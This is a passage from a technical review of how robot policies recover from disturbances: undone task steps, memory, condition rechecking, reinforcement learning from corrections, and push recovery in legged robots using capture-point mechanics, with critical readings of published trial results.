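In the third case, the robot has to open the drawer to check that the pen is still there. Checking saves time on average if qL > c, where q is the probability that the pen was removed unseen, L is the time lost if the removal goes undetected, and c is the time a check takes. If there is a 2% chance that the pen is gone, and discovering this later would waste 15 minutes, checking is worthwhile if it takes less than 18 seconds.

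The salt causes the opposite problem, because the step still holds but leaves no visible trace. A policy without memory may add salt twice.

### Acting on the current observation or on the history

A policy without memory chooses actions from the current observation o and the instruction ℓ, while a policy with memory chooses them from a history h:

π(a_t | o_t, ℓ) or π(a_t | h_t, ℓ), where h_t = (o_(t−k), …, o_t)

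Here k is the number of earlier observations in the history, in the notation of *BPP* (2026), a method that selects important past images.

As with the closed drawer, a policy without memory confuses situations that look alike. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) describes a robot that has to pick up a cube three times and then press a button. The scene before the second pick looks much like the scene before the third, so the image doesn't show how many picks remain. In *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a policy without memory picked up a radio and moved on to putting it down without first pressing the button.

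History can resolve these cases, but it also gives the network more ways to learn the wrong rule. *Workspace Models* (2026) describes "copycat" behaviour, where a policy repeats its previous actions. In most demonstrations, an arm that has begun to withdraw from a shelf keeps withdrawing. A policy that has learned to continue its last movement will therefore keep withdrawing after a tester takes the cup off the shelf, even though the cup is in view.

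Newer policies may be less prone to this. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found that modern diffusion policies made too little use of their past actions, compared with the demonstrators. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues also report good results without any special training against copying, which they suggest may be due to their large and varied dataset. (Their system, MEM, appears again below.)

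Memory can also lead a policy to treat elapsed time as progress. A common design samples past images evenly over the episode and labels each with its time. If the robot waits for a minute, images of the pause fill part of the memory even though nothing has changed. An undone step could cause a worse mismatch, because the time labels keep increasing after the task has returned to an earlier stage.

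### Undone steps in the PRTS trials

*PRTS* describes tests of undone steps on real robots. In a block-placing task, people moved the block before the robot grasped it, took it away while the robot was carrying it and returned it to the pick-up area, and moved it back after the robot had placed it and was returning to its resting position. In a gear-assembly task, they moved one gear back to where it had started after the robot had fitted three. The robot picked up that gear and fitted it again.

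The paper reports that PRTS recovered "consistently" in roughly five trials on each of four tasks, but it includes no success table and calls the trials qualitative stress tests. Even five successes in five trials would be compatible with a true recovery rate as low as about 55%.

The comparison policies failed in different ways. π0 continued through its usual phases, and all three interruptions disrupted it. π0.5 followed a block that moved before the grasp, but when people undid a completed task, it often behaved as if the task were still complete.

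Neither PRTS nor π0.5 has a memory of earlier steps, so something in π0.5's current observation must have led it to stop. The arm's position is a likely cause, because an arm returning to rest normally means that the demonstration is over. Even a visible change can therefore be hard to respond to, because the policy has to give the block's position more weight than signs that the task has ended.

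### Scoring progress toward the goal

*PRTS* attributes its recoveries to pretraining that teaches the network to estimate how close the robot is to its goal. The network encodes the observation and planned actions as one vector, φ(s, a), and the instruction as another, ψ(l), and uses their inner product as a progress score.

During training, a program compares each instruction with observations and actions from many tasks. Training raises the scores of pairs from the right task relative to pairs from other tasks, and favours moments near the end of a demonstration. A moment t in a demonstration of length T has weight γ^(T−t), with γ = 0.995. A moment 100 steps from the end has about 61% of the final moment's weight, and one 400 steps from the end has about 13%. With ideal training, the score becomes

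φ(s, a)ᵀψ(l) = log Q_l(s, a) + C(l)

Q_l is the probability of reaching the goal, discounted so that later success counts for less, and C depends only on the instruction. If someone moves a finished item back to where it started, the scene looks like it did earlier in the task, so the score should fall.

The paper plots the score for one demonstration of putting two shoes in a box. The score rose, with some dips, from 0.28 at the start to 0.57 when the box was nearly closed. When the experimenters scored the same actions against an instruction about a soy-sauce bottle and a paper cup, the score stayed between 0.04 and 0.20. Nobody undid a step in this demonstration, so the curve doesn't show whether undoing one would lower the score.

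The score shapes the network during pretraining, but it doesn't choose the robot's actions. A separate module later learns to produce the motion from demonstrations. A version of PRTS trained without the scoring objective did worse on altered LIBERO scenes, but the intervention trials compared PRTS only with π0 and π0.5. Those policies differ from PRTS in other ways, so the trials don't establish that the scoring objective caused the recoveries.

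*Event2Reward* (2026) includes lost progress in its scoring. When a fruit falls from the gripper and the robot picks it up again, the score should decrease after the fall and increase after the new grasp.

### Rechecking every condition

Engineers can also write down what each step requires and have a program check it continually. A *behaviour tree* does this with a branching set of checks and actions. If its first check is whether the can is in the drawer, taking the can out makes that check fail, and the program returns to the branch that puts it there. (Some trees also remember which steps have passed, which can prevent this.)

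Paxton and colleagues developed a related method, *robust logical-dynamical systems*, in *Representing Robot Task Plans as Robust Logical-Dynamical Systems* (2019). Each step has a condition for starting, a condition for continuing, an expected effect and a control policy.

1. It reads the latest estimate of the world, 10 to 30 times a second.
2. It starts with the last step in the plan and works backward until it finds one whose conditions hold.
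3. It runs that step's policy briefly, then checks again.

Suppose the robot has opened a drawer and is carrying a can toward it when someone pushes the drawer shut. Placing the can requires an open drawer, so the robot puts the can down and reopens the drawer. If someone puts the can away for the robot, the program skips the remaining steps. The program selects each step based on the current state, so it doesn't have to track who caused either change.

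Paxton and colleagues also prove that the robot eventually reaches its goal if each step leads to the next with probability at least p, where p > 0. For N steps, the expected number of transitions between steps is at most N/p^N. With five steps and p = 0.9, this bound is about 8.5. The guarantee does not hold if a tester closes the drawer every time the robot opens it, because p is then zero.

In a test of the method in a simulated kitchen, the robot had to put objects in a drawer. Five seconds after the robot first opened the drawer, the simulator paused and closed it by a random amount.

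| Method (10 trials per setting) | Success, undisturbed | Success, drawer closed | Mean time, undisturbed | Mean time, drawer closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of steps | 60% | 0% | 56 s | No successes |
| Fixed order, with a new plan when conditions fail | 100% | 100% | 57 s | 84 s |
| Continual rechecking | 100% | 100% | 52 s | 78 s |

The paper's text says that 60% of the undisturbed fixed-order trials failed, while its table gives 60% as the success rate. The drop to zero shows that the fixed plan couldn't handle the undone step. Rechecking and replanning both could, but ten trials are too few to show which was faster. In trials on a real robot, people also closed the drawer, pushed the hand and moved the can, but the paper gives no success rate for those trials.

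*Reactive Temporal Logic-based Planning and Control for Interactive Robotic Tasks* (2024) uses logical rules in a similar way. Its planner runs at 200 Hz. The paper shows a robot dropping an eraser after a person disturbs it, then picking the eraser up again.

These programs need accurate information about the world. If someone secretly removes a can from a closed drawer, the program may keep using an old estimate that places the can inside, even if it checks that estimate 30 times a second.

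### Giving a language model the results

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia et al., 2022) uses a large language model to choose the robot's next skill and gives the model written feedback after each skill. *Success* feedback covers only the latest action, so it is still positive if someone removes the first block after the robot has placed a second. *Scene* feedback lists all the subgoals that currently hold, so the subgoal for the first block drops off the list.

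The language model's instructions included an example of redoing a lost step, so the model could copy this behavior. In the example, the pink and grey blocks were in place, but after the robot moved the orange block, only the orange one remained on the list. The planner then moved the grey block again.

In simulation, Huang and colleagues added random errors to the images and the robot's movements. Across eight tasks with 50 trials each, success averaged 43.0% with success feedback and 50.8% with scene feedback, and scene feedback did better on every task. Both versions also received a list of objects, but the version with scene feedback could write out its reasoning before acting, which may explain some of the gain.

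They also ran 120 trials with a mobile robot in a real kitchen, some with people interfering. SayCan, the comparison method, used a language model without feedback.

| Success without → with interference | SayCan | Success feedback | Success and object feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 50.0% → 12.5% | 62.5% → 25.0% | 75.0% → 33.3% |
| Manipulation and driving | 50.0% → 0.0% | 50.0% → 25.0% | 75.0% → 75.0% |
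| Drawers | 83.3% → 0.0% | 83.3% → 44.4% | 100.0% → 44.4% |

Feedback clearly helped overall, but each figure is based on fewer than seven trials on average, and a person supplied the object feedback. People interfered by making the current skill fail, so the robot had to retry it or choose another. These trials don't test whether the planner would return to a step it had already finished, and success feedback would not have prompted it to do so.

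Scene feedback depends on reliable detection. In ten kitchen episodes, one object detector missed 28% of the objects. If four objects from finished steps were on the table and a program treated each undetected one as an undone step, it would wrongly reopen at least one step about 73% of the time, assuming the misses were independent.

### Can a robot's memory be revised?

*MEM* (2026), by Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, gives a policy a memory that combines recent video with a written summary of earlier events. This memory supports tasks of up to 15 minutes. After each stage, the policy rewrites the summary using the previous version and its current observations. A typical entry records that the robot has placed a plate in a cabinet.

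If someone later takes the plate out, that entry still correctly records what happened, but it is misleading about what is in the cabinet now. The policy could correct the entry from a new image, but it may not have learned to. Torne and colleagues created the training summaries by giving a language model the robot's subtasks and whether each had succeeded, so a summary would include the plate's removal only if those records did.

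Senthilkumaran, Wickramarachchi and colleagues addressed this problem in *REMM* (2026). Their system controls an unmodified VLA, G0.5, by giving it one short instruction at a time. It keeps a permanent record of events and a separate list of facts that the evidence currently supports. Each completed goal is linked to the fact that shows it was achieved:

object inside bowl → goal complete

If later images show the object outside the bowl, the program withdraws the first fact and then the second. Other completed goals stay complete. The program then adds a repair step, which comes next if it involves the same objects as the current step and at the end otherwise.

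To avoid false alarms, the program accepts a change seen in the images only if two observations agree and its confidence is at least 0.8. It never withdraws a fact just because the detector fails to find an object. This prevents the detection errors described above, but may make the program slow to accept a real removal. The robot also finishes its current skill before starting a repair.

The experimenters ran 51 trials on a real robot with three systems: REMM, G0.5 alone, and G0.5 with an adapted version of another memory system, HiMe. In some trials, a person interfered while the robot was moving objects. In others, the robot had to remember a sequence or follow a hidden object.

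| Measure | REMM | Comparison systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress when people disrupted transport | 91% | 57% for the better one |
| Average progress when recalling a sequence, in some trials with a disturbance | 70% | 43% for the better one |
| Tasks fully completed, all trials | 10 of 17 | HiMe: 2 of 16; G0.5 alone: 0 of 18 |

Memory helped in this experiment, at least when the robot could revise it. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the numbers are small, the mix of tasks differed between systems, and an operator assisted in two of REMM's ten full completions. Senthilkumaran and colleagues note that the physical trials don't show whether linking goals to facts works better than rechecking each goal, as a behaviour tree does.

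The experiment doesn't show that ordinary memory makes recovery worse, either. HiMe completed two tasks and the robot without memory completed none, a difference too small to interpret. Pakdamansavoji provides some indirect evidence from a test that left a changed scene as it was but reset the arm and the policy's memory to their state at the start of the instruction. When the change affected only the images, every policy did worse after this reset. But the reset changed both the arm and the memory, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

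Other systems try to keep errors out of the record. *AGM* (2026) moves to the next step in its list only after verifying an event that matches the current step, so a failed grasp doesn't count as progress. *FastHarness* (2026) can return to an earlier subgoal and check that it still holds before continuing. In one sorting task, it detected that the robot was about to drop a toy rabbit outside a basket, corrected the motion, and then confirmed that its earlier progress was intact. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) instructs its planner to use old images to understand what happened and the newest ones to decide what is true now.

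*μVLA* (2026) includes a simulated task, TakeItBack, that requires a policy to combine the current image with memory. An object starts in a marked goal area, a disturbance moves it away, and the marking disappears. The policy can see where the object is now, but it has to remember where the object belongs. The disturbance is part of the task, however, so a policy can learn to expect it.

A closed drawer would allow a stricter test. After the robot had put a pen inside, the tester would open the drawer and either take the pen or leave it, in some trials within the camera's view and in others out of it. A robot that goes back whenever a hand touches the drawer would return even when the pen was still inside, while one with a reliable memory would return only when it had seen the tester take the pen. In the out-of-view trials, the robot could succeed only by opening the drawer to check.

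## Does learning from the robot's own attempts produce recovery?

Reinforcement learning can teach a robot to recover from disturbances that nobody has shown it how to handle. But in trials with counted outcomes, robots succeeded after a disturbance 20% to 74% of the time, depending on the method. Most of the methods also relied on human corrections during training.

A robot that learns from its own attempts should learn some recovery. Demonstrations contain few mistakes, but a robot practising by itself often drops things, and its training data includes both the drop and whatever it tried afterwards.

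### How a reward can teach a robot to go back

Many reinforcement-learning methods estimate Q(s, a), the total reward that the robot can expect after taking action a in state s. In *Q-learning*, training moves each estimate toward

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

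Suppose a cup has slipped out of the gripper. The robot gets a reward of 1 for lifting the cup and 0 for anything else, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| State | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper above the cup | Grasp and lift | 1 |
| Cup dropped, gripper elsewhere | Move back above the cup | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Cup dropped, gripper elsewhere | Carry on to the shelf, which ends the attempt | 0 |

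The robot will therefore go back after a drop, although nobody labelled that move as a recovery. Going back and lifting the object can be learned from different attempts. If the robot moved back above a cup in one attempt but ran out of time, and in another started above a cup and lifted it, training can join the two into a recovery that the robot has never completed. But the robot must have tried each step, and random movement may take a very long time to produce a useful one.

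### QT-Opt and the tennis ball

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) used Q-learning to teach seven robot arms to pick objects out of bins. The arms made over 580,000 grasp attempts in about 800 robot-hours. At first a script chose their movements and succeeded 15–30% of the time. The learned policy took over data collection once it succeeded in half its attempts.

Each attempt could last up to 20 steps. The robot received a reward of 1 if it was holding an object above a certain height at the end, and a small penalty for each step before that. Levine and colleagues' earlier system predicted only whether the next grasp would work. QT-Opt's network also assigns value to movements that lead to a successful grasp later, such as separating a block from its neighbours or reopening the gripper for a firmer hold.

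After another 28,000 attempts with the latest policy, the robots succeeded in 96% of 714 attempts on objects not used in training. The earlier system succeeded in 78%.

Kalashnikov and colleagues also counted successes in trials where they pushed a tennis ball away the first time it was between the robot's fingers. QT-Opt still picked up the ball in 28 of 38 attempts (74%), compared with 4 of 25 (16%) for the earlier system. The gap is too large to be chance, but reinforcement learning may not explain all of it. The earlier network did not control the opening and closing of the gripper, so it had fewer ways to try again.

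QT-Opt had probably practised for something like this push, because the robot often caused similar disturbances itself in training. Its bins held several objects at a time, and a clumsy grasp can easily send one rolling. The 96% success rate comes from a varied set of objects, so the difference between 96% and 74% doesn't measure how much the push lowered success.

The discount factor, γ, also affected results. In a simpler version that used only camera images, ordinary grasping succeeded 53% of the time with γ at 0.9 and 28% with γ at 0.7. A reward ten steps away keeps 35% of its value at 0.9 but only 3% at 0.7, so a low γ barely rewards starting a long correction.

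### Hours of practice with a person helping

QT-Opt's data took four months to collect. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) reduced training to hours with HIL-SERL, a method described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*.

1. A person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
2. The robot attempts the task, and a separate network gives a reward if the camera images show success.
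3. The person takes over when the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble, then returns control.
4. Training draws equally on the human data and the robot's own experience to update the value estimates and the policy.

The takeovers resemble DAgger, in which an expert labels the learner's mistakes. But HIL-SERL also estimates how much reward each action leads to, so it can learn actions better than the human's corrections.

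In 100 undisturbed trials per task, HIL-SERL succeeded every time on tasks such as inserting a memory card and fitting a car dashboard. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took 6. Imitation learning averaged a 49.7% success rate, and in most tasks it had the same number of practice episodes and a similar number of corrections.

Luo and colleagues also disturbed the trained robots. They moved the motherboard while a robot was inserting a memory card, reshaped and moved the timing belt, and forced grippers open during the handover and dashboard tasks. The robots followed the moving part or grasped the object again. The paper gives no success rates for these qualitative examples, so the 100% success rate applies only to undisturbed trials.

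The paper credits these reactions to exploration during reinforcement learning. That is plausible for regrasping, but the way the robot represents positions also helps it handle moved parts. Each training episode starts with the gripper in a random place, and the policy receives positions relative to that start, so the effect is much like moving the target. The same design could also help a policy that learns by imitation.

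### Counting recoveries

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, tested HIL-SERL with counted disturbances alongside their own method, SiLRI. They start from the observation that people correct a robot consistently in some states and clumsily in others. SiLRI trains the policy π to minimise

[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) ‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (λ(s) + 1)

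β(s) is an estimate of what the person would do in state s, and λ(s) sets how closely the policy has to follow it. Where people act consistently, λ rises if the policy strays from their actions. Where their actions vary, the policy has more freedom to follow its own value estimates.

The comparison also included ConRFT, which trains a VLA further with reinforcement learning and imitation, and HG-DAgger, which only imitates demonstrations and corrections. All the methods trained for the same length of time. The table gives successes in 15 trials per task, calculated from the published rates, first without a disturbance and then with one.

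| Task and disturbance | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin that the tester moves as the gripper nears the lid | 14 → 1 | 14 → 5 | 15 → 7 | 15 → 14 |
| Push a T-shaped block that the tester moves during the push | 8 → 4 | 4 → 3 | 7 → 4 | 10 → 7 |
| Hang a decorative knot that the tester moves just before the grasp | 8 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 15 → 8 |
| Pick up a spoon that the tester moves just before the grasp | 13 → 4 | 7 → 4 | 13 → 9 | 13 → 12 |
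| All tasks, of 60 | 43 → 13 | 25 → 12 | 35 → 20 | 53 → 41 |
| All tasks, as percentages | 72% → 22% | 42% → 20% | 58% → 33% | 88% → 68% |

SiLRI did best with and without disturbances. After a disturbance, HIL-SERL succeeded about as often as HG-DAgger, so reinforcement learning alone did not produce more successes. ConRFT's lead over HG-DAgger in disturbed trials could be due to chance.

The three reinforcement-learning methods kept a larger share of their undisturbed successes than HG-DAgger did. When disturbed, HG-DAgger lost 70% of its successes, compared with 52% for HIL-SERL, 43% for ConRFT and 23% for SiLRI. The bin task gives the clearest comparison because all four methods almost always succeeded when nobody moved the bin. When the tester moved it, HG-DAgger succeeded once and SiLRI 14 times.

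SiLRI's performance dropped most in the knot task. The arm usually moved above the knot's new position, but the gripper failed to close. Zhao and colleagues had trained the gripper command by simple imitation and only the arm's movement by reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that rewards helped the arm recover, although the difference may also arise because opening and closing a gripper is a different problem from steering an arm.

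HIL-SERL scored 42% without disturbances, far below the 100% in its own paper. The tasks were different, and Zhao and colleagues let objects move up to 30 cm along each axis without restricting the gripper's rotation, whereas they describe earlier setups as covering less than 10 cm. HIL-SERL may therefore have needed more training time, and its results with disturbances may reflect incomplete training more than the method itself.

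### Giving credit within a failed run

A failed attempt may still contain a good approach or a successful correction. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) trains a VLA with Physical Intelligence's RECAP method, which is meant to separate these parts from the mistakes.

The robot runs the task, sometimes with human corrections, and a person labels each attempt as a success or failure. A value network then learns to predict how many steps remain until success. In simplified form, the *advantage* of the next N steps is

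A = (steps remaining before) − (steps remaining after) − N

Suppose the network estimates that folding a shirt will take 60 more steps. The robot drops the shirt, and ten steps later the estimate is 80, so the advantage is 60 − 80 − 10 = −30. The robot then picks the shirt up, and after ten more steps the estimate is 50, so the advantage is 80 − 50 − 10 = +20. Training can then label the drop as bad and the recovery as good, even though both happened in the same slow attempt. The VLA learns from all the data, with an extra input that marks each action as good or bad. Developers then run it with that input set to "good".

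Amin and colleagues report that RECAP more than doubled the rate of completed work on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. Robots could achieve these results by correcting their errors or by making fewer of them, so the figures don't measure recovery separately.

Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, apply a similar idea directly to recovery. They train π0.5 in two stages.

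1. A program cuts each recovery at the point where the correction begins and saves the correction as a separate episode. The policy trains on these corrections and on ordinary demonstrations. If the mistake stayed in the episode, the policy might learn to make the mistake before correcting it.
2. The policy then trains on complete runs, with a value from 0 to 1 attached to every moment. Successful runs and corrections get 1, and the actions that led to an error get 0.

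For failed runs without a correction, the value at step t of T is

v_t = V(1 − t/T)³

where V measures how closely the run resembles successful ones. If V is 0.8, the value is 0.58 a tenth of the way through and 0.10 at the halfway point. The policy can still learn from the early approach, while the final error gets a value near zero. During use, the value input stays at 1, and no separate program has to detect failures.

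Much of this data does not come from the robot's own attempts. In simulation, a planning program supplies the corrections, and many of the errors are artificial. On the real robots, people deliberately steer the arms into bad states and then demonstrate how to recover.

### What FRBench measured

The accompanying benchmark, FRBench, injects four kinds of error in simulation: the gripper closes too early, opens during a lift, aims a few centimetres off target, or grasps at the wrong angle. Its data covers 46 two-armed tasks and includes 6,392 recoveries. In the main test, the simulator held the gripper open for about a second as the grasp began. Over ten tasks, RePO-VLA succeeded in an average of 37.0% of attempts in standard scenes, compared with 15.0% for π0.5. In randomised scenes, the averages were 43.0% for RePO-VLA and 15.4% for π0.5.

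These averages include two tasks, opening a laptop and pressing a stapler, at which π0.5 succeeded about as often with the disturbance as without it, presumably because neither depends much on a grasp. Excluding those tasks, π0.5 averaged 3.5% and 4.0%, and RePO-VLA averaged 25.0% and 32.5%.

RePO-VLA's results may also come from fewer trials than π0.5's. The paper describes 50 runs per task, but all 20 of RePO-VLA's disturbed success rates are multiples of 10%, which is very unlikely with 50 runs but certain with ten.

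In the real-robot tests, a person moved an object, interfered with the robot's arms or made an object slip. The paper's main result, an increase from 20% to 75%, comes from two tasks, pouring water and folding a towel, with ten trials each. The table combines the two tasks and includes a version of RECAP that Liufu and colleagues trained on the same number of recoveries.

| Training | Recoveries per task | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed |
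|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, successful demonstrations only | 0 | 7/20 | 4/20 |
| RePO-VLA | 50 | 8/20 | 6/20 |
| RePO-VLA | 100 | 14/20 | 13/20 |
| RePO-VLA | 200 | 16/20 | 15/20 |
| RECAP | 50 | 11/20 | 6/20 |
| RECAP | 100 | 15/20 | 12/20 |

Success without a disturbance rose almost as much as success with one, so the improvement may largely reflect better general skill at the task. RePO-VLA and RECAP performed about equally well with 100 recoveries. But the comparison left out RECAP's repeated rounds of practice on the robot, so it doesn't test whether such practice helps.

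With 50 recoveries per task, the second training stage brought no clear benefit. Across all four real-robot tasks, the complete method succeeded in 12 of 40 disturbed trials, compared with 15 for the first stage alone and 8 for π0.5.

### Rewards, corrections or more data near failure?

Luo and colleagues separated some of these influences by removing parts of HIL-SERL. The figures are success rates in undisturbed trials.

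| Training | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitation learning with demonstrations and corrections | 29% | 41% | 46% (demonstrations only) |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Corrections made a large difference in the first two tasks, but imitating them was not enough. People seem to lead the robot to useful states that it might never find alone, and rewards seem to let it improve on what people did there. An experiment with SiLRI on the undisturbed bin task is consistent with this. Removing the reward-based part of training greatly lowered success, while removing the imitation part delayed a similar result by about 13 minutes.

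The range of training data can matter as much as the learning method. In simulation, Kalashnikov and colleagues trained QT-Opt on recorded steps from different sources, using 300,000 steps each time. The trained policy succeeded in 20% of attempts when the steps came only from a scripted policy, 37% when they came only from a half-trained policy, and 86% when they came equally from both. Each source had succeeded in about 30% of its own attempts.

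OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) provides similar evidence from a real robot. The project also measured performance after disturbances during a run, but a simpler block-turning experiment is more useful here because it kept the learning method fixed. It compared two policies, each trained in simulation for about 14 days. Engineers chose by hand how much the simulated conditions varied for the first policy, while a program widened the variation for the second as that policy improved.

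In simulation, the policy trained under a narrower range of conditions turned the block to an average of 42.5 target orientations per run, out of a possible 50, and the policy trained under a wider range averaged 40.5. On the real hand, they averaged 2.7 and 13.3 over ten trials. Both policies used the same kind of reinforcement learning, so the wider range of training conditions probably explains the difference. This experiment tested the move from simulation to a real hand, but a policy that has to recover also needs to cope with conditions outside a narrow training range.

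More data near failure doesn't automatically help, though. In LIBERO-Recover, policies recovered only about two to three percentage points more often after training on human recoveries. In the towel task, Liufu and colleagues trained two policies on the same successes, failures and recoveries. The policy trained with value labels succeeded in 70% of disturbed trials, compared with 20% for the one trained without them. Each policy had only ten trials, so the gap could be partly chance, but it suggests that a policy needs some way to tell a correction from the mistake before it.

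The bin task remains the best evidence that rewards improve recovery from a tester's disturbance. HG-DAgger succeeded in 1 of 15 disturbed trials and SiLRI in 14, although both used the same network design, training time and human operator. But the two policies learned from different data, because they made different mistakes during training and the operator stepped in at different moments. SiLRI may have recovered more often partly because its own attempts had taken it to situations that were more useful to learn from.

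## How are legged robots tested with pushes?

Testers shove a legged robot or hit it with a swinging weight, and check whether it stays on its feet. Many of the robots tested this way learned to walk by reinforcement learning. These tests have an advantage over most tests on robot arms because a push has a definite size and testers can use simple mechanics to predict what the robot must do to avoid falling.

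Staying upright after a shove is called *push recovery*. A short push changes the robot's velocity before its body has moved far. The size of the push is its *impulse*, which is the force multiplied by the time it lasts. This equals the robot's mass times its change in velocity:

J = FΔt = mΔv

If someone pushes a 50 kg robot with 250 N for 0.1 seconds, the impulse is 25 N·s and the robot's velocity changes by 0.5 m/s. A 50 N push for 0.5 seconds has the same impulse but gives the robot more time to respond during the push.

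Pratt, Carff and colleagues (2006), in *Capture Point*, describe three ways a robot can respond to a push. After a light push, the robot can sway, pressing harder with its toes or heels to slow its body. It can also swing its trunk or arms, as people do to keep their balance. After a harder push, it has to step.

### Where the robot has to step

A *capture point* is a spot on the ground where the robot can step and come to a complete stop. Pratt and colleagues first calculate it for a simple robot, a single mass that stays at a constant height z on a massless leg.

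Let x be the position of the mass along the floor and p the position of the foot. The leg pushes along the line from the foot to the mass. To keep the height constant, the vertical part of this force must equal the weight, mg, so the horizontal part is mg(x − p)/z. Dividing by the mass gives

ẍ = (g/z)(x − p)

The further the body is from the foot, the faster it accelerates away. Until the next step, the following quantity, called the orbital energy, stays constant:

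E = ½v² − (g/2z)(x − p)²

Suppose the robot puts its foot down ahead of its moving body. If E is positive, the body passes over the foot and keeps going. If E is negative, the body stops short and falls back. If E is zero, it comes to rest directly above the foot. Setting E to zero and solving for p gives the capture point:

p = x + v√(z/g)

For a mass at a height of 1 m and a push that adds 0.5 m/s, the second term is 0.5 × √(1/9.81), or about 0.16 m, so the robot should step 16 cm ahead of its centre of mass. If its foot already reaches that far, it can stop without stepping. If its toes end 12 cm ahead, the largest push it can absorb by pressing on them adds about 0.38 m/s, which is an impulse of 19 N·s for a 50 kg robot.

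Swinging the body expands the single capture point into a *capture region*. If a motor increases the angular velocity of a trunk with moment of inertia I by Δω, the robot's forward velocity falls by IΔω/(mz). With I = 2 kg·m² and Δω = 5 radians per second, the 50 kg robot loses 0.2 m/s, and its capture point moves back from 16 cm to about 10 cm, within reach of the toes. This reduction is an upper limit, because a real motor needs time to spin up the trunk and has to stop it before the joint reaches the end of its range.

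The 16 cm figure also assumes that the robot steps immediately. While the old foot carries the weight, the distance from that foot to the capture point grows as

d(t) = d₀ e^(t√(g/z))

When a push tips a robot whose center of mass is 1 m high, the distance from its standing foot to the spot where it must step to stop doubles about every 0.22 seconds. If that distance starts at 16 cm and the robot needs 0.3 seconds to put its other foot down, the step has to land 41 cm ahead of the standing foot. Pressing down through a point 10 cm further forward on the standing foot during those 0.3 seconds reduces the step to about 25 cm. A walking robot that reacts half a second late has probably fallen, whereas a robot arm with the same delay may still pick up a moved cup.

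When the whole capture region is out of reach, the robot needs at least two steps to stop, if it can stop at all. Real robots may need extra steps even after smaller pushes. The controller in *Omnidirectional Capture Steps* (2013) aims to recover in one step, but delays, imperfect motors and the simplified model can prevent that step from fully correcting the disturbance, so the robot has to take more.

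Researchers still use and extend this theory. Schuller et al. (2026) develop a related three-dimensional theory in *Grounding the three-dimensional divergent component of motion* and test it on the humanoid TORO. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) builds classical balance theory into the reward. In simulation, the resulting policy brought the capture point of a Unitree H1-2 humanoid back inside the area covered by its feet. After pushes of 300 N or more, the robot also braced itself with its hands, a response that the simple pendulum model leaves out.

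### Training with random pushes

Developers usually train walking policies in simulation, and they often push the simulated robots at random. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained the four-legged robot ANYmal this way in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulating thousands of copies at once. Every 10 seconds, the simulator changed the velocity of each robot's body by up to 1 m/s forward or backward and up to 1 m/s sideways. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and about 20 minutes for rough ground.

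The policy's observations include the velocity of the robot's body, so a push shows up in the next observation. The policy needs no memory of the push because the current velocity, posture and ground shape contain most of what it needs to choose a response. It also acts 50 times a second, so it avoids the long gaps between observations that large action chunks cause.

Training with random pushes makes a legged robot more stable, but it also means that a test push may resemble pushes the robot has already practiced. If a robot has trained on pushes of up to 1 m/s, staying upright after a 0.5 m/s push is weak evidence that it can handle anything new. The ability is still useful, since people and objects will bump into the robot. A tester who moves a cup, by contrast, usually creates a situation that is missing from the demonstrations.

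Training ranges also differ between robots. *HuMBLE* (2026) trains the Unitree G1 humanoid with random pushes that change its velocity by up to 0.3 m/s along each axis, and two versions of Atlas with pushes of up to 0.5 m/s. A forward push of 0.4 m/s would therefore be outside the G1's training range but inside Atlas's.

A simulated push may also differ from a real one of the same size. A simulator can change the whole body's velocity instantly, while a hand on the shoulder acts for a fraction of a second and also twists the robot. To test whether a robot can recover from pushes unlike those in training, testers could report the training range, then increase the impulse beyond it and vary the location and duration of the push. If the success rate fell sharply just outside the range, the robot would probably have learned little beyond the pushes it practised.

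### What recent push tests found

*Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) described learned push recovery as promising in simulation but disappointing on real humanoids. More hardware evidence is now available, but among the tests covered here that report counts, the largest were still run in simulation.

*RecoverFormer* (2026) pushes the torso of a simulated 35 kg G1 from eight directions, with 200 episodes for each force. Each push lasts 0.1 seconds, and the robot has to stay within 45° of upright and return to stable standing within 10 seconds. *iGPC* (2026) pushes a simulated humanoid twice while a handrail is within reach. It compares a policy that can grab the rail with one that uses only the robot's legs, in 512 matched trials for each range of velocity change.

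| Simulated robot | Change in velocity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1, pushes of up to 100 N | Up to 0.29 m/s | Recovered every time |
| G1, pushes of 250–300 N | 0.71–0.86 m/s | Recovered in over 68% of episodes |
| Humanoid using only its legs | 2.0–2.5 m/s | Fell in 18.4% of trials |
| Humanoid using only its legs | 2.5–3.0 m/s | Fell in 40.4% of trials |
| Humanoid that can grab the rail | 2.0–2.5 m/s | Fell in 4.9% of trials |
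| Humanoid that can grab the rail | 2.5–3.0 m/s | Fell in 17.2% of trials |

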